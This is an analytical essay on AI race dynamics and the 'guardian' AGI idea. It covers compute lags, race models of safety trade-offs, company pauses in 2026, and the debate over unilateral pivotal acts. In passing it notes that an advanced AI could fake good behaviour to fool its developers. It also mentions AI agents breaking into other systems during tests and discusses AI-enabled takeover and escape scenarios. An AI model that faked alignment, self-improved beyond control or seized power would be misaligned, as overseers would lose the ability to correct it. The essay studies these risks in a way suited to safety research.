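The month counts also leave out the resources that each side can use to catch up. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. A follower needs less compute than the pioneer did, so this advantage may not secure a lead of several years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a median factor of 16 a year, or about 60 if the data are weighted differently.

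If the follower has *k* times less compute and the amount needed falls by a factor of *a* each year, it can match the pioneer after ln *k* / ln *a* years. If *k* and *a* are both 16, this takes 12 months; if *a* is 60 instead, it takes about eight. The calculation is crude because it assumes each country puts the same share of its national compute into one training run. Still, 12 months is close to the 13-month lag that 80,000 Hours cites as what researchers would expect from computing power alone.

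The measured lag is about half that. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. It cites an estimate that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as quadrupling their chips would. That would reduce *k* from 16 to 4, and the formula then gives six months. The match with the measured lag is probably partly luck, because every number is rough, but it suggests why a huge hardware advantage gives such a short lead.

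The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter rules on renting chips in Asia and stronger defences against distillation might extend the Chinese lag to nine months. A guardian builder that never released its model would make copying harder still, but would lose the income from selling access.

American policy already treats the lead as time the country can spend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they are ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. For a guardian, the answer in principle is that the lead has to exceed *c* − *D*. With China seven months behind, the 11-month conversion in the second example needs a further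 delay of about four months. With an American competitor seven weeks behind, the same conversion needs a further delay of more than nine months.

### Pulling away before the rival arrives

A front-runner might not need to finish in time if it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, becoming so much stronger that its rivals no longer mattered. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom says this depends mainly on the speed of the takeoff, which is the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and on the lag between the front-runner and the next project. He thought a lag of a few months to a few years was typical of past races for strategic technologies. For example, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

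If the takeoff lasts hours or days, the first project will almost certainly complete it before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if the takeoff lasts months or years. The leads measured in 2026 fall near the short end of his range, so a front-runner would need a takeoff of weeks or a few months to be confident of finishing alone.

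The final gap, and therefore the strategic value of a lead, also depends on how steep the rise is. If research output doubles every *T* months, a project that is *L* months ahead on the same curve has 2^(*L*/*T*) times the output of its follower. With a doubling time of a year, a four-month lead gives it only about 1.26 times as much output, which is not enough to dominate anyone. With a doubling time of one month, the same lead gives it 16 times as much.

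Followers can keep pace by copying published ideas, hiring people who know the leader's methods or stealing its model. Bostrom expected a front-runner to depend less on outside ideas once its AI did most of the work of improving itself. Secrecy would then hinder it less and each improvement would speed up the next, so a small lead could grow. His conditional argument is persuasive, but it does not establish that AI will reach this stage while one project is ahead, or that progress will then be fast.

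Even if rapid self-improvement can give a project a decisive advantage, that advantage would go to whoever let their AI improve itself first, and a cautious guardian builder has reasons not to. Goertzel's Nanny would resist raising its own intelligence rapidly. A builder who stops for a year of tests also gives a reckless rival time to start its own takeoff. To gain the advantage, the builder would have to begin the takeoff before it finished testing, which runs the same risk the guardian is meant to prevent. It could try to stop the takeoff once the system was strong enough for the job, but it would need enough control over a rapidly changing system to do so.

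### Whether automated research widens the lead

AI already does part of the work of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities, and according to the news site Help Net Security they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

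Some outside evidence comes from Epoch AI, which found that contributors to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, merged very-high-effort work on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. But effort in producing code is an input, and a fourfold rise in it need not make models improve four times as quickly. Anthropic's percentage has the same weakness, because an AI can lead a quarter of the projects while progress is still held up by the few decisions that people make or by a shortage of available chips.

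Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) judged that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Acceleration would sustain itself if, for example, each round of improvements produced AI that let researchers complete the next round in 80 per cent of the time. If the first round took six months, the next would take 4.8 months, then 3.84, and so on, and any number of rounds would fit into 30 months. But if useful ideas became harder to find faster than AI sped up the search, each round might take 10 per cent longer than the one before. Progress would still be faster than without AI, but there would be no takeoff.

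Acceleration below that threshold could still widen a lead if the front-runner alone had it. CFR suggests that the American lead over China may be growing because US companies use AI to develop their next models. AISI reported that two American models from April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever seen. It warned that the lag it had measured did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat those jumps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the best American systems.

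This is weak evidence that automation is the cause. China's chip shortage and the new barriers to distillation could produce the same result, and Epoch's average for open-weight models had risen only from three months to four. Comparing American laboratories gives more direct evidence against the idea. Anthropic and OpenAI both report rapid automation, and neither has pulled far ahead of the other. If competitors adopt similar tools at about the same time, they all speed up and the leader gains no extra time to build a guardian.

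If a laboratory kept its best model for its own research, rivals could not copy the model's answers, and the laboratory could gain a lead that published scores would not show. It would know how far it was ahead of the released models, but not whether a rival had secretly made similar progress.

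## How competition shortens the time spent on safety

A builder whose lead is too short can still finish first if it does less testing. In the earlier example, a guardian takes 21 months to train, test and deploy, and its builder has a four-month lead. If nothing delays the rival, the builder must lose the race or skip most of the work that makes its system trustworthy. The rival can skip safety work too, so each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Several researchers have built mathematical models of this choice, and in 2026 the leading AI companies faced a version of it in public.

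### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model *n* teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability *x*, uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

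Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. At *e* = 0 it does not care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that the maximum skill, µ, expresses how hard it is to build the AI compared with making it fully safe. If µ is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that skimping on safety gains little, but if µ is small, a reckless team can easily beat a skilful one.

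Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B has 0.6, and that both know these figures. A's lead, written Δ, is 0.3. To win, B must choose a safety level more than 0.3 below A's. If A chooses *s*, B can get almost *s* − Δ by winning, or *s*(1 − *e*) by letting A win. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, and if A went any higher, B would have a reason to compete. A's safety level is therefore

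*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 0.5, A chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. B could win only by dropping its own level to just under 0.3, and it would gain nothing by doing so, because it values a win by A at half of A's 0.6. With an enmity of 1, A has to lower its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. A wins in both cases and B never builds anything, but A would have chosen total safety if B had not been competing.

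The formula gives a rough idea of what the guardian builder in the earlier example might do. Suppose total safety takes the full 21 months and safety rises evenly with the time spent. A four-month lead then gives a Δ of 0.19, and the chance of disaster is 81 per cent at an enmity of 1 or 62 per cent at 0.5. If AI assistants cut the work to 11.1 months and the lead to two, Δ is 0.18. Tools that speed up both sides reduce the builder's shortfall in months, but in this example they hardly change the share of the safety work it must give up.

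### What the teams know about each other

Teams may not know how far ahead they are. Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge and average the risk over all possible random assignments of capability. In the table, *k* = *en* − *e* + 1.

| Capabilities a team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Average chance of disaster | The same for larger µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, not even its own | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*), if µ < *en* | 0 |
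| Only its own | *x*/*k* | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*k*), if µ < *k* | *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if µ < *e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) |

The formula for teams that know nothing comes from considering a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. The team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*).

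Putting numbers into the formulas gives these chances of disaster, in per cent:

| Teams | *e* | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 72 | 67 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does, but not when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At µ = 5 and enmity *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3 to 1.3 per cent.

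The race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks. The table shows that learning the other teams' capabilities as well reduces the risk at low enmity but increases it when both *e* and µ are high. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams might sometimes do better to keep what they know secret, though they add that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

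Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) use a related model in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* and reach a more favourable view of openness. In their model, states cut safety drastically when they learn they are close and compete less when they learn they are far apart. Public information is usually less risky than private information. The disagreement matters less for a guardian builder in 2026, because in both models the danger is greatest when rivals know they are nearly level, and the leading laboratories can see from their published scores that they are.

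### Safety advances that make a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how a guardian builder's new safety technique could increase the danger if its rivals copy it. In the paper's model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, use a cautious version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of finishing first, but it carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt the other state too. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it without risk, unless the other state has already ended the race.

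Making the powerful version safer reduces the danger of each use but makes states more willing to use it. In one example from the preliminary draft, one state is a step ahead and enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. When the powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, neither state need use it. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind can still hold back. Below 17 per cent, both use the most powerful version they have at every stage. An advance that cut the risk from 21 per cent to 16 could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the total risk. This point comes sooner when enmity is high, because hostile states would have used the powerful version anyway.

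In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead always allows more safety when teams are fully informed. Stafford and colleagues find that this holds if enmity is moderate or the trailing state is too weak to have much chance of winning. But if enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety because it cannot win otherwise, and the risk falls if it catches up. A hostile rival a few months behind a guardian project seems to fit this description. That lead might be too short to finish the guardian but long enough to push the rival into cutting corners.

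### When a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone

It seems natural that builders would slow down if they thought the catastrophe would be bad enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes this with a model based on real options theory, the branch of finance that puts a value on being able to postpone an irreversible investment. Uncertainty normally makes waiting more valuable. Tan considers two states that are ready to deploy AGI. The prize is worth *V*, deployment costs *I*, the AGI is safe with probability π, and a catastrophe costs each state *R*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

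- for the state that deploys first, π*V* − (1 − π)*R* − *I*
- for the other state, −(1 − π)*R*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is therefore better than coming second whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *R* is. But going first has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*R*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where each state rushes to deploy although it expects to lose by doing so. If *I* is 1, π is one half and *R* is 10, the region covers prizes from 2 to 12. Doubling *R* raises the upper limit to 22.

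The size of the catastrophe is irrelevant only to a builder who is convinced that its rival will not wait. Tan compares going first with watching an equally unsafe rival go first, and leaves out the possibility that both wait while π improves. He justifies this by arguing that the race has already begun, so each side assumes the other will accelerate. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the decision before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that a high shared risk rules out perpetual racing between two firms, and that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

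A guardian builder is likely to be convinced of that, and to believe that its own system is safer. Tan adds this belief to the model as a "saviour premium", equal to *R* times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. Suppose the builder gives its own AGI a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's a 40 per cent chance. With the same figures as before, the premium is 10 × 0.1 = 1, which covers the cost of deployment, so the builder would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. The more the builder fears catastrophe, the sooner it deploys, even though it gives its own system a 50 per cent chance of causing one. The premium depends on the builder's beliefs rather than the systems' actual safety, and two builders can each believe that their own system is safer.

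Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for the damage, and sharing the prize. In the first example, the suicide region disappears if the state that comes second still receives about 45 per cent of the prize. A rival that has a guardian imposed on it has no such share to expect unless the builder can credibly promise one.

### How well the models fit a guardian

The idea of a single winner fits a guardian better than most technologies, since a guardian's purpose is to stop other projects. That purpose also suggests that enmity would be high. A rival that expects a guardian to close its laboratory for good may regard the guardian's success as nearly as bad as a disaster, even if it would have tolerated losing an ordinary commercial race. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

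However, the race in the model ends when one team has its AI, whereas a team building a guardian must still convert its AI into one. One could represent this extra work by giving the guardian team a lower capability, which would shorten its lead or put it behind. A guardian can also fail by missing another project that then causes a disaster. The models don't include this outcome, so they understate the ways a hurried guardian could go wrong.

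Researchers learn about safety by working with the models they have, so safety is not something a team chooses only once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains how a race reduces that learning. If development goes twice as fast, more capable systems replace each generation of AI in half the time, so researchers get half as much safety work out of it. A guardian builder that counted on AI assistance to shorten its tests would lose part of that help.

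None of these models uses estimates of enmity or the cost of safety from a real AI race, so their percentages are illustrations of how the factors interact, not forecasts. The models do predict that builders slow down when they are well ahead and give up safety when a hostile rival is close.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The best American models were often only weeks apart, so that exception could apply most of the time.

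Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down that summer, after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI paused training on its latest model for just over two weeks before it released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In late September OpenAI announced another pause, which the Associated Press reported would last until the company was confident in additional safeguards.

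Tan predicts that "warning shots", disasters too small to end the race, will not deter anyone from accelerating. The summer incidents did change how the companies acted, so a warning can interrupt a company's work even while its rivals continue. But the interruptions lasted weeks, and OpenAI soon caught up with its rivals. This fits a weaker version of Tan's claim, that a scare delays the next step without changing the reasons for taking it.

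Some of the pressure to slow down came from inside the companies. Employees of frontier laboratories published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and two Anthropic researchers resigned. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) quotes one of them, Jacob Coxon, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The other, Joe Benton, said they were underinvesting in safety and left to work on independent evaluations. Resignations can make it harder for a company to race, because rivals compete for the same few experts, but they also leave fewer people inside to object.

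On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, but not to halt training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. His first step was for each company to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and Anthropic committed itself to this alone. He then proposed coordination among companies in democratic countries, parts of which he thought would need government support, followed by coordination with authoritarian governments.

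The models help explain the order of the steps. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability can be dangerous, but Amodei's evaluators would mainly check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments. If each team could see that the others were not skimping on safety, they could agree on more safety than any of them would choose alone. However, evaluators who work inside a laboratory also learn how close it is to its next advance, which competitors would like to know.

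Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. He added on 13 September that the companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He pointed out that Meta had delayed a model voluntarily. In the race models, separate decisions of this kind cause the problem, because each team keeps cutting safety until further cuts no longer benefit it.

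A company loses much less by agreeing to evaluators than by giving up time, but in November Anthropic gave up some time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. A typical leading model had held first place for seven weeks, almost the same length of time, so the delay was a real sacrifice by the standards of the industry. It was also more than the February policy seemed to require. But Amodei had asked for one or two years, and six weeks is only about a ninth of a year.

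Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from its most dangerous stage, in which case the waiting periods would total 84 days.

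Tan cites Amodei as someone who races to keep less careful rivals from getting there first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects that description. He says Anthropic's strategy is to show that responsible practices are possible and get competitors to copy them, not to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is then running two races at once and drawing others into both. A guardian builder could not make Amodei's distinction, because its plan depends on finishing first.

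The motives behind these statements are hard to judge from outside. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for a slower one. A leader benefits from an agreement that preserves its position and can be careful with less risk of falling behind, so it would say much the same thing out of sincere concern or self-interest. A company that was behind and gave up its chance of catching up would be better evidence of sincere concern. Outsiders also cannot measure how much a pause set a company back. OpenAI's August pause covered the training that prepares models for release, but its researchers could continue other work.

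All these companies could also expect another chance. One that lost six weeks in November could try to regain them with its next model, and it knew that its rivals' new models would not permanently put it out of business. A project building a guardian might pause for six weeks and find that a rival had ended the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage is more likely to decide them. A company's willingness to lose a few weeks in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that it would do the same when it believed those weeks were decisive.

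## Deploying the guardian without asking others

A project that believed a few weeks would decide the outcome might install its guardian without asking anyone. This requires no negotiation, so any builder far enough ahead could do it, including one the rest of the world would never have chosen. The builder could be a laboratory, a state or an alliance, and the guardian would need very different abilities in each case.

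### The case for acting alone

Yudkowsky makes the best-known case in *AGI Ruin*. He starts by forecasting that other projects will soon follow the leading one, so a laboratory that declines to build AGI leaves others to build it, and they may not care about safety. His example in 2022 was Facebook AI Research, whose leaders, he wrote, vocally disdained all talk of safety.

A safe but weak system would not stop Facebook's researchers from destroying the world when they caught up six months later. Somebody therefore has to use a powerful AGI to stop the other projects "while the number of actors with AGI is few or one". Every later entrant is another opponent, possibly with an AGI as strong as the guardian.

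He expects that restraint among the leading developers would only postpone the danger, and treaties, as Bostrom points out, are slow, which makes the timing worse. If these premises are right, a builder that has a safe and powerful AGI but leaves its rivals alone is letting one of them cause the catastrophe. Objections about property or consent then look minor, because the rivals and their governments would die too.

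Yudkowsky does not advise any laboratory to try this with present methods. An AGI able to do the job could also kill everyone, and he compares it to a nuclear core that stays safe only while people actively maintain its design. The builders would have to get it right on the first attempt that mattered, and he believes nobody is on course to do that. Although he argues in the same essay that somebody must act, he also gives reason to expect that whoever tries will fail.

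His term "pivotal act" does not require a lone actor either. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* traces the term to a 2015 article on the website Arbital, which used it only for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Under that definition, a group of governments could carry out a pivotal act by treaty. Most people seem to have picked up the term from context without reading the article.

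### A laboratory or a state

A laboratory that acted alone would have offices, staff and computers in some country. The government there could arrest the staff and take over the AGI as soon as the laboratory moved against anyone, and foreign governments whose projects had stopped working would press that government to do so. A small country might not be able to protect the laboratory, because larger powers would want the system too. To be safe from all of them, the laboratory would need a guardian strong enough to defy its own government, and using it that way would be close to a coup.

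A state already has police, intelligence services and armed forces, and it can slow its rivals before the guardian exists. In the condition *L* + *D* > *c*, a laboratory by itself has only *L*, but a state can add to *D*, for example with export controls on chips. Barnett and Scher (2025) call such an effort a "US National Project" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They oppose such a project but think the American government is likely to pursue one.

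In Barnett and Scher's scenario, the US government first helps AI companies protect their models and algorithms from theft and tightens export controls. It then takes increasingly direct control of development, perhaps by nationalising companies or forming a partnership with them. AI systems take over AI research and improve rapidly, and the United States uses the resulting superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It could then shut down competing projects and perhaps force other countries into an American-led international order. As historical comparisons, Barnett and Scher cite the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which each cost about half a per cent of GDP in their peak years.

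Barnett and Scher take the scenario from essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei published in 2024, and they admit that they may have misrepresented positions that were often vague. Aschenbrenner and Amodei argued for a lead held by the democracies, not for an AI guardian, and a country can stay ahead without having an AI close everyone else's laboratories. But Barnett and Scher cite Amodei for a goal that comes close to a guardian's purpose, a large military advantage that its holder could use to reduce the AI risks other countries create.

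By 2026 Amodei wanted to use the lead to slow down and eventually to coordinate with authoritarian governments. This position gives little support to anyone who wants to impose a guardian.

### What has to go right

Whoever builds the guardian, the plan works only if the system is safe enough, the builder's home government agrees or takes part, technical superiority becomes lasting control over other people's projects, and the people who hold that control do not abuse it.

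According to Barnett and Scher, the first condition can fail because alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its developers intend, is hard, or because a project rushes and gets it wrong even though it is easy. The developers might not notice the failure, since an advanced AI could fake good behaviour very convincingly. Barnett and Scher suggest that a project might be safer if it aimed at one specific strategic capability and kept its AIs less intelligent, but Yudkowsky's objection that no weak system can do the job applies here. They also suggest seeking an economic advantage with AIs that replace human workers, without pushing AI research further. That might suit a country with a long lead, but economic growth would probably take years to give it power over a foreign laboratory.

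A government that takes part has to bring in or shut down the other domestic developers. It could offer them money, chips and protection from spies, or compel them under laws such as Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put national defence orders ahead of a company's other work. Pooling their resources could lengthen the country's lead and would end the race between American companies. But a conversion that takes 21 months, as in the earlier example, can easily run past an election, and the next government may want to cancel the guardian or give it a different job.

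Gaining control over other countries is harder than building a better AI. Barnett and Scher point out that even a superintelligence might be unable to prevent nuclear retaliation, in which case its owner could not safely force a nuclear power to close its laboratories. The measures needed to secure the world might also be technically impossible, or too invasive for the public to accept. The leader could instead demonstrate what its AI can do, promise to share the benefits, or convince other governments that uncontrolled AI threatens them too. These methods only work if other governments cooperate, so a project that relied on them would be moving towards the treaty route.

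Altogether, Barnett and Scher count seven ways for a national project to fail, roughly in the order in which they would occur:

1. The United States loses its lead.
2. Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or hostile states.
3. War breaks out, or rivals sabotage the project.
4. Hardware or software reaches a limit.
5. The AI is misaligned.
6. The project never gains a decisive advantage.
7. The government abuses its power or cannot bring itself to act.

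Any one of these would defeat the project. If the project had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each one, given that it had avoided the earlier ones, its chance of avoiding all seven would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be about 21 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show how a plan can look promising at every step and still be more likely to fail than to succeed.

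### Power in the hands of one builder

Whoever controls a guardian decides which projects it stops. A company could classify a competitor's product as dangerous, and a government could do the same with another country's military research. Surveillance that can find a hidden AGI project can also find journalists' sources and political opponents.

Two of the governance failures that Barnett and Scher describe are hard to prevent together. Someone in the project might use the AI to seize power, or the project might never use its AI for fear of such abuse. Safeguards against the first make the second more likely. Suppose, for example, that five officials vote on each use of the guardian, and that each independently has a 90 per cent chance of approving a justified use and a 20 per cent chance of approving an abusive one.

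| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance that a justified use goes ahead | Chance that an abusive use goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 3 | 99% | 6% |
| 4 | 92% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.03% |

Three or four approvals would be a reasonable compromise here, but only because the officials judge independently. If one president had appointed all five, or if they all relied on the guardian for information, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and five approvals might be worth little more than one.

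Barnett and Scher also ask how to make a national project keep its commitments, and suggest whistleblowers and outside verification. These normally work because courts, voters or rival states can act on what they learn, but none of them could easily overrule a guardian that operates worldwide and resists capture. A unilateral builder would also create the kind of world authority that Bostrom feared could entrench a despotism, before anyone had agreed on its limits. The best time to set limits is before the guardian works, while the builder still depends on people who can withhold labor, chips and electricity.

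An alliance could divide the power further by giving each member a veto, but as with the five officials, every additional veto makes it harder to act in time.

### Critch's objections

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch published two essays against the unilateral route in 2022. In the first, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022), he responds to an argument he had heard from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. He objects to AGI teams planning to shut down all other projects "forcibly", meaning by violating, or threatening to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. This includes sabotage, threats, and AI-generated media campaigns that get competitors closed by legal means.

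In his view, much of the harm comes from the intention itself, years before anyone acts on it. The team has to hire people who will accept a highly adversarial attitude to the rest of the world. Other institutions then become reluctant to work with it. As the team grows, its members know each other less well, and they may suspect that new colleagues with different opinions plan to defect. If the team obtains a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves, and may act rashly.

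The second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), warns the head of such a company that employees willing to violate another company's boundaries for the greater good might do the same to their own employer, by taking the AGI and using it themselves.

Rivals will probably learn of the plan, because staff move between laboratories. They will fear losing control over the future, and they may fear for their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong. Critch expects them to race harder and take more risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, this would count as an increase in enmity, and doubling enmity can halve the safety of the guardian project.

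Critch gives no example of a laboratory that adopted such a plan and suffered for it. He reports with relief that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to endorse the idea, so they had not tested his predictions. His prediction about rivals seems more likely to be right than the one about quarrels among the staff, because a company that learned of a plan to destroy its computers would be foolish to do nothing. Staff quarrels are less certain, since some secretive organisations with hostile aims have kept their members loyal for decades.

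Critch also denies that the act is necessary. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it very carefully, and that if the first safe project lets the others continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually (although he would say "the world", not the first project, lets them continue). But this does not mean the first project has to stop them by itself. A company approaching AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first, and it can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

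He thinks humanity should be able to shut down hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely, but he objects to AGI developers planning to hold that power. In his second essay he imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can disable equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built a part of it. He considers the process safer because the change happens in pieces and no single group alarms everyone else. He does not claim that humanity will manage to coordinate such a process.

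The second essay quotes with approval Yudkowsky's claim that no AI can be both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop every other AGI. Yudkowsky concludes that builders have to make a dangerously powerful system safe, while Critch sees the danger as a reason for nobody to try to stop every other AGI alone.

### Replies to Critch

In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky replied that Critch's alternative sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the network and monitor every computer in the world, and what force they would use against countries that refused. Another commenter asked what would happen if a system in the United States detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. A network that can disable equipment in a country that never agreed to it is coercive, however many institutions built it. But if several of those institutions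 had to approve its use, it would still be harder to abuse than a system with one owner, so dividing the work keeps that advantage despite Yudkowsky's objection.

Critch's argument about necessity depends on how easily outsiders can be persuaded. A commenter on his first essay pointed out that people who favour unilateral action generally expect persuasion to fail. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations does not help if they have no way to make it care. The commenter considered them pessimistic about institutions rather than guilty of a fallacy. Another commenter thought that many of them would admit their own plan will probably fail, but expect regulation to do even worse.

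This seems a fair reply, and it makes the disagreement partly about evidence. After the incidents of 2026, some laboratories slowed down and their leaders asked for coordination, which is the kind of response Critch hoped for. But their pauses lasted weeks, and his plan needs governments to respond before the first AGI is ready and to keep up the pressure for years.

A third commenter argued that a project with less technical ability needs more political power, and vice versa. Someone with unlimited technical ability could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement without help, while someone with unlimited political power would need no AI. Any realistic plan requires some of both. Critch welcomed the idea. This trade-off counts in favour of a state or alliance over a laboratory, because a builder with more political support can use a weaker AI, which is easier to test and align.

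The objection about intentions is also somewhat weaker once the guardian exists. A laboratory that never planned a takeover, but now has a system it trusts, has not spent years frightening its rivals. It has to compare the harm of acting with the harm of letting other projects continue. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that waiting could be dangerous because, when several people have AGIs that obey them, the first to use one without restraint probably wins. The essay compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others, except that it is played only once and the number of players keeps growing.

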